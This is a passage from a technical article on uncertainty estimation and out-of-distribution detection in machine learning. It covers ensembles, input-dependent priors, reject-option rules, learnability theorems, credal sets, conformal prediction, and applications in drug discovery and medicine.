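and its variance across members is 0.0099, which is the exact posterior variance. At x = 3 the variance is nine times as large, or 0.089, as in the GP calculation. If every member instead fitted the same observation with the same penalty and no random slope or noise, all of them would agree exactly, and the ensemble would report no uncertainty anywhere.

In neural networks, training also changes the trainable part's outputs away from the data, so it might cancel the fixed part there too. Ray's comparison included EpiNet, a later method from Osband and colleagues that adds a small network with random inputs to a classifier and also has a frozen prior network. Its average AUROC was 87.5%, compared with 86.7% for an ordinary network and 88.3% for a deep ensemble. EpiNet did better than the ordinary network on house numbers but worse on noise images, where deliberate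 disagreement might be expected to help most. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds in Ray's other experiment, and EpiNet differs from an ordinary network in more than its prior.

Varying the architecture or hyperparameters can also create disagreement, by making the ensemble members extrapolate differently. For example, suppose models with the linear, RBF and periodic kernels are fitted to a single observation, y = 1 at x = 1. At x = 3, they predict 2.97, 0.13 and 0.99. An equal mixture of them has a variance of 1.77, of which 1.41 comes from the differences between their predictions. The highest variance of any single model is 0.98. At x = 1, the models agree and the mixture's variance is only 0.0099.

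The disagreement between methods thus becomes a measure of uncertainty. But the mixture predicts 1.36 at x = 3, which is worse than the periodic model's prediction if the function really is periodic. The approach also depends on which models the user includes. Including several models that share an assumption, like the five tree-based methods in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, adds little.

Segonne and colleagues describe an intermediate approach from 2020 that trains the members of an ensemble to disagree as much as possible on artificial inputs spread uniformly over the input space. They consider it a strong assumption that these inputs represent unfamiliar ones well.

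### A prior that depends on the test input

In all these methods, the user makes the assumption before seeing the inputs that need predictions. Slavutsky and Blei's own method, VIDS (variational inference under distribution shift), lets each new input change the prior on the weights. With two classes, let p_i be the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to class 1 at training input i, and p* the probability it assigns at the new input. The prior is then proportional to

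p*(1 − p*) × Π p_i(1 − p_i).

The first factor is 0.25 if the weights give the new input a 50% probability of belonging to one class, and 0.0099 if they give it 99%. The prior therefore favours weights that predict 50% over weights that predict 99% by a factor of about 25. Adding two imaginary observations at the new input, one from each class, would have the same effect.

A prior that favours predictions close to 50% can help when the training data leave some weights undetermined. For example, if a corner pixel lights up for the first time, its weight starts to affect the prediction, and the prior favours values of that weight that bring the prediction close to 50%. This raises the entropy of the prediction but may not increase the disagreement between draws from the posterior. If some draws were nearly certain of one class and the rest nearly certain of the other, pulling them all towards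 50% makes them agree more.

The prior also adds two imaginary observations at every training input. With a flexible model and one real label per input, the most probable value for the correct class's probability would be only 2/3. In artificial tests, Slavutsky and Blei reduced the weight of the term containing the prior to 0.005, which is equivalent to counting each real label 200 times. This removes most of the underconfidence. It also makes the two imaginary observations at the new input very weak, except in their effect on model weights that the data hardly determine.

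The posterior now depends on the new input, so recomputing it for every input would take too long. VIDS instead trains a second network that takes the new input's features and a summary of the training set and returns a distribution over the last layer's weights. To imitate distribution shift, it trains this network on many small random samples of the training data, which differ from the full set by chance. A penalty encourages similar performance across samples.

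On the problem with the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, VIDS gave higher uncertainty in the gap than at the edges. Its accuracy was 90.0%, level with the best of the other methods, and its calibration error was 1.1%, compared with 1.8% to 9.9% for the others. It also had the lowest error on an artificial regression problem where the test inputs covered twice the range of the training inputs. Slavutsky and Blei didn't compare VIDS with a version that had a fixed prior, so these results don't show how much the adaptive prior contributed.

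Slavutsky and Blei also prove that with enough random samples, at least one will probably resemble the test distribution, if the training data cover the same regions. This can't explain the results on real images. In those experiments, one group made up 10% of the training data and 90% of the test data, and VIDS used samples of 20 images. The chance that such a sample matches the test proportions, with exactly 18 images from that group, is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and training drew only a few hundred samples. VIDS was more accurate than the other methods tested in all six image experiments, but the paper reported only accuracy there, so it is still unknown whether its uncertainty on real images rises where the assumption predicts.

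## Choosing assumptions for a particular application

Kernels, context images and activation functions are ways of imposing an assumption that someone has already chosen. The choice itself depends on the application. For a machine that reads handwritten digits, a user could make it in four steps:

1. Name the shifts to expect. A reader that sorts British mail will meet letters, because British postcodes contain them. A reader of cheque amounts will rarely meet a letter, but it will meet new pens and bad scans.
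2. State which regularities should persist under those shifts. An 8 drawn with a thicker pen is still an 8, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9.
3. Put a cost on a wrong answer and a cost on referral to a person.
4. Invent some unfamiliar inputs and check what the prior predicts for them.

The third step is easy to skip because most benchmarks report AUROC or coverage but not the consequences of decisions. Steiner asked for benchmarks built on decision problems, which would provide a criterion for good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

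### What the letter B should cost

Suppose a classifier gives 8 a probability of 0.9 for a B-shaped image. A wrong answer has a loss of 5, and referral has a loss of 1. If every input is a digit, the answer "8" is wrong 10% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the classifier should answer. If half of the images like this one are not digits, every answer is wrong for that half. Answering then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, so the classifier should refer the image. The two options have equal expected loss when one in nine such images, or about 11%, are not digits.

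The right decision also changes with the costs. If a wrong answer costs 20, answering costs 2 on average even when every input is a digit, so referral is better. If referral instead costs 3 because nobody works at night, answering is better even when half of the inputs are not digits.

We can use these numbers to calculate the loss from the behaviour that Steiner questioned, in which a network gives all ten digits equal probability for a B. Such a network would always refer the image. If every input is a digit, this causes an unnecessary loss of 0.5 per image. If half the inputs are not digits, it causes no unnecessary loss, because answering would incur a loss of at least 2.5 even if the classifier identified every digit correctly.

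Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the general rule. Let r(x) be the expected cost of answering if x is familiar, π the share of inputs that are OOD, and q(x)/p(x) the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. If referral costs 1 and answering an OOD input costs 5, the machine should refer x when

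r(x) + (5 − 1) × π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x) > 1.

With r = 0.5 and a density ratio of 50, the left side is 0.70 if 0.1% of all inputs are OOD, so the machine should answer. If 1% are OOD, the left side is 2.52 and the machine should refer.

With no OOD inputs, only r(x) remains. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) attributes the resulting rule to Chow, who proposed it in 1970. With these costs, the rule refers any image whose top class has a probability below 80%. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also combines class probability with a density ratio, and both Chow's rule and rejection by density are special cases of its method.

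A detector that uses only one of the two quantities can have a high AUROC and still accept more inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Franc and colleagues compared scores on artificial data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The density ratio alone had an AUROC of 88%, as high as the combined score's, but 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepted were misclassified, against 13.3% for the combined score. The classification risk alone couldn't meet both limits.

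They concede that costs are hard to set because the units often differ. For example, a misread postcode delays a letter, while a referral takes up a clerk's time. A user can instead fix the two acceptance rates, as in that comparison, and minimise errors among the accepted inputs. The best score is again a weighted sum of r(x) and the density ratio. The user no longer has to set costs, but still has to say what the OOD inputs look like.

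### Checking the prior on invented inputs

A prior on weights is easier to judge by the outputs it produces than by its formula. One can draw many settings of the weights from the prior, compute the network's outputs for some invented inputs (a letter, a blank page, an inverted digit), and check whether those outputs are plausible. For the deep network with a standard normal prior on every weight, this check would show outputs hundreds of times too large.

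In a classifier, the check gives the probability of each class before training. *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns* (2020) points out that these probabilities can unintentionally be very uneven for a given input because of how the features interact with the architecture and the prior on the weights. Suppose a network with five classes gives one class a posterior probability of 93%. If its prior probability was 20%, the data raised the odds 53-fold. If it was 5%, they raised the odds 252-fold. This multiple, called the Bayes factor, measures the effect of the data separately from the prior. Scoring inputs by the Bayes factor instead of the posterior probability produced significantly fewer false positives on OOD data in three of the paper's four datasets.

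The check works only for inputs that someone thinks to invent. It can expose an absurd prior, but it can't show that a sensible-looking one is right.

### Why familiar data can't settle the choice

We can't use familiar data to choose between assumptions that differ only on unfamiliar inputs, just as we can't use it to determine the weights of dead pixels. Two models whose predictions differ only on unfamiliar inputs will have the same accuracy, log loss and calibration on any held-out set of familiar data, however large.

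Real models usually differ a little on familiar data, but that difference may not predict how they compare on OOD inputs. In *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, the prior with the fewest OOD false positives varied by dataset. Uniform and Laplace did best on one, and Laplace, Cauchy and normal did best on the others. The ranking on familiar data didn't match the ranking on OOD data. Similarly, in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, tuning on familiar data didn't predict gains under hard shift.

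A more useful test set differs from the training data in the way the user expects future inputs to differ. For example, a hospital could hold out all the scans from one machine. The result supports an assumption for that kind of shift, but the user still has to argue that the next machine will differ from the others in a similar way.

### When OOD detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that, under broad conditions, no algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to detect every kind of OOD input, so a better algorithm doesn't remove the need to choose assumptions. Their theorems concern a collection of possible situations, each with its own familiar distribution, OOD distribution and share of OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest risk its class of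 detectors allows in every situation, at a rate that holds for all of them.

One obstacle is overlap between familiar and OOD inputs. If the two distributions are identical, the best detector accepts everything when OOD inputs are the minority and rejects everything when they are the majority. The training data contain no information about the share of OOD inputs, so no algorithm can be right in both cases. The theorem requires only some overlap in one situation, provided that the share can take any value. The class of detectors must also be able to get the error down to zero on familiar data and on OOD data, though not necessarily with the same detector.

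Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, some detector in the class would flag it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs its detectors can label in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on the number of inputs a detector can accept.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks and scores computed from them, such as the maximum class probability, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 by 28 images with 256 grey levels. But one algorithm that succeeds in such a space accepts the exact images it has seen and flags all others, so learnability in this sense doesn't guarantee a usable detector.

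The positive results need further restrictions. A nearest-neighbour detector works with enough data if the familiar classes are themselves learnable, the input space is closed and bounded, and a minimum distance separates familiar from OOD inputs. In near-OOD detection, overlap may make learning impossible. One of their examples is digits against letters, where some scrawls could be either a B or an 8. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the impossibility results from risk to AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs. They conclude in both papers that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

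Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic. They assume the user knows the share of OOD inputs. Detection can then be learnable even with some overlap, because the algorithm only has to approach the lowest achievable risk. They also let the amount of data needed depend on the situation. Even so, they prove that a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee learnability, because OOD inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to the algorithm's samples, however many it has.

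Stronger assumptions make detection possible, and each one determines a detector. The detector accepts an input only if the assumption and the training data together rule out that the input is OOD. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 4. If the user assumes a gap of more than 0.8 between familiar and OOD inputs, the detector accepts everything within 0.8 of a training input. If the user assumes that the familiar inputs fill one unbroken interval, it accepts everything from 1 to 4. Only the first detector accepts 4.5, and only the second accepts 3. The user can't tell from the training data which assumption is right, because both detectors accept every training input.

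Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties of this kind. A user who can say which property holds has a reason to trust a detector that relies on it.

### Keeping a set of priors

When nobody can defend a single assumption, robust Bayesian analysis keeps a set of priors, applies Bayes's rule to each and reports the range of answers. The resulting set of probability distributions is called a credal set. For example, suppose the two-class process has a symmetric Beta prior whose parameter a can be anything from 0.1 to 10. The predicted probability of class 1 ranges from 52% to 92% after one observation of class 1, but only from 69.6% to 70.0% after 700 cases of class 1 in 1,000. The width of the range shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

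Uncertainty about the share of images like the B-shaped one that are not digits matters only if it could change the decision. If the user believes the share is between 0% and 10%, the expected loss from answering is at most 0.95, less than the loss of 1 from referral, so the machine should answer. If the range is 20% to 50%, the expected loss from answering is at least 1.4, so the machine should refer the image. The decision is open only if the range includes about 11%, where the two losses are equal. A cautious user could then choose the action with the smaller worst-case expected loss. For a range of 0% to 50%, that action is referral, with a loss of 1 compared with 2.75 for answering.

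The user still has to choose the set of priors. If a can be any positive number, one observation gives a range from just above 50% to just below 100%. That range doesn't overstate what is known, but it is too wide to be of much use. Adding more priors can only widen it, so the user has to exclude some to get a useful range.

### Measuring how wrong the model could be

Another option is to measure how wrong the model would have to be before its prediction changed. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that this suits distribution shift because it doesn't require an estimate of the gap between the training and test distributions, which nobody can measure without labelled test data.

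Let P be the model's joint distribution over features and classes. Mix it with a small share ε of any other distribution, and raise ε until some mixture predicts a different class. The worst mixture puts all of its share on the runner-up class at the same features f. If Δ is the joint probability of the predicted class and f minus that of the runner-up and f, the prediction changes when (1 − ε)Δ = ε. The robustness is therefore

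Δ / (1 + Δ).

Suppose the model gives two inputs the same class probabilities, 95% and 5%, so an ordinary confidence score is the same for both. If the features of the first have a probability of 0.02 and those of the second have a probability of 0.00002, their Δ values are 0.018 and 0.000018, so the second is about a thousand times less robust.

That global version did badly in experiments on 14 small datasets. A local version, which perturbs the model's own parameters, did better. Detavernier and De Bock tested the measures on a naive Bayes classifier by rejecting the least reliable predictions first and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. The local measure beat the global measure and all six uncertainty scores on 6 of the 14 datasets. With only 50 training cases and 20% of their feature values corrupted, it beat them all on 9. The margins were small. On average,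 the local measure was about 1 point worse than the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction in the ordinary setting and 0.8 points better in the harder one.

The user still chooses which perturbations to consider, and the large gap between the global and local versions shows that this choice matters. Both versions also require a model of the joint distribution, and the experiments used only discrete features. Detavernier and De Bock leave image classification to future work.

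### Conformal prediction with uncertain weights

Weighted conformal prediction requires weights that measure how much more common each kind of input is at test time than in the calibration data. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in these weights. For each threshold y, its method returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the outcome is at most y.

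In the simplest version, the method first selects calibration cases similar to the new one. Suppose there are nine, each with the same weight as the new case, and six have outcomes of at most y. The new case could fall on either side of y, so the bounds are 6/10 and 7/10. Now suppose each true weight could be anything from half to twice its estimate. For the upper bound, the method doubles the weights of the new case and the six low outcomes and halves those of the three high ones, which gives 14/15.5, or 90%. For the lower bound, it halves the weights of the six low outcomes and doubles those of the new case and the three high ones, which gives 3/11, or 27%.

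The bounds also widen for inputs that are rare in the calibration data. With exact weights, a new case that has 91 times the weight of each calibration case gets bounds of 6% and 97%. The wider the bounds, the closer the method comes to abstaining. Unlike a GP, it doesn't need a kernel to represent uncertainty on these inputs.

Jonkers and Ziegel prove that if the true weights lie within the assumed limits with a given confidence, the band contains a calibrated forecast with at least that confidence. In their experiments, the bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data. The simple calculation also assumes covariate shift, so it gives no protection when the relation between input and outcome changes, as happened with the air-quality sensor in its first winter.

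### Disagreement as a warning

A simpler precaution is to run several methods with different assumptions and refer an input when they lead to different actions. Comparing actions is better than comparing uncertainty values because the size of those values may mean little. In the experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues, for example, a GP with an 80% confidence threshold would refer inputs far from the data, while most of the networks would answer them.

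Disagreement between methods gives no warning when they all share the same wrong assumption, as the tree-based methods did on the building data. Adding more methods isn't always safer, because a method whose assumption is plainly wrong for the application will trigger needless referrals.

### Cases from chemistry and medicine

Drug discovery suits choosing assumptions deliberately because chemists can list many of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Estimates of the number of drug-like molecules range from 10²⁰ to 10⁶⁰, and laboratories have tested only a tiny, biased selection. In *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions*, Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2023) used chemical knowledge to help decide where a prior over the network's predictions should apply. They drew context points from large databases of molecules and set the prior at those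 points.

They then split a dataset of biological activity so that the test molecules differed strongly from the training molecules. They report substantially better accuracy and calibration than pre-training on unlabelled molecules, domain adaptation methods, and ensembles. Those methods differed from theirs in more than the prior, so chemical knowledge may not account for all of the gain.

In *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*, Lechuga Lopez, Rudner and Shamout (2023) designed a prior for networks that identify acute conditions from hospital time series and chest X-rays. They trained the networks with mean-field VI and report more reliable predictions than ordinary and Bayesian networks gave. They describe the prior as data-driven, so the study tests a tailored prior more than a doctor's stated belief.

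A chosen prior doesn't always perform best. Monte Carlo dropout did better than Rudner and colleagues' method on the eye scans from India. Tim Rudner co-wrote that study and the two above, so independent groups still need to confirm how well this approach works in practice.

### Could a deliberate choice be a confident mistake?

A user's stated assumption can be wrong, and a strong assumption removes the uncertainty that would have exposed the error. Suppose an engineer assumes that heating load stops rising above 25% glazing. Her model would make the same error as the tree-based methods, with equally narrow intervals, and colleagues might trust it more because an expert designed it.

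One reply is that the alternative also makes assumptions. The trees' predictions levelled off at 25% glazing, although no engineer had chosen that behaviour. Once someone writes the assumption down, a colleague can object that larger windows lose more heat, but few people could raise the same objection to a variance of 1 on every weight.

Users can also include some doubt about the kernel in the prior. With one observation of 1 at x = 1, the periodic kernel predicts 0.99 at x = 31, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A user who is 90% sure of the periodicity could give the other 10% to the RBF kernel. The observation is equally probable under both kernels, so it doesn't change these weights. The mixture predicts 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.44, more than four times that of the periodic kernel alone.

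The mixture protects the user only against the alternatives it includes. If the function is a straight line through the origin, with a value of about 31 at x = 31, the mixture is almost as wrong as the periodic kernel alone. Referring more inputs can limit the damage from such errors. If a wrong answer has a loss of 5 and a referral has a loss of 1, a needless referral adds at most 1 to the loss, so a user unsure which assumption to choose has a reason to prefer the one that leads to more referrals. That reason weakens as referrals increase, because a machine that refers every input saves no work.
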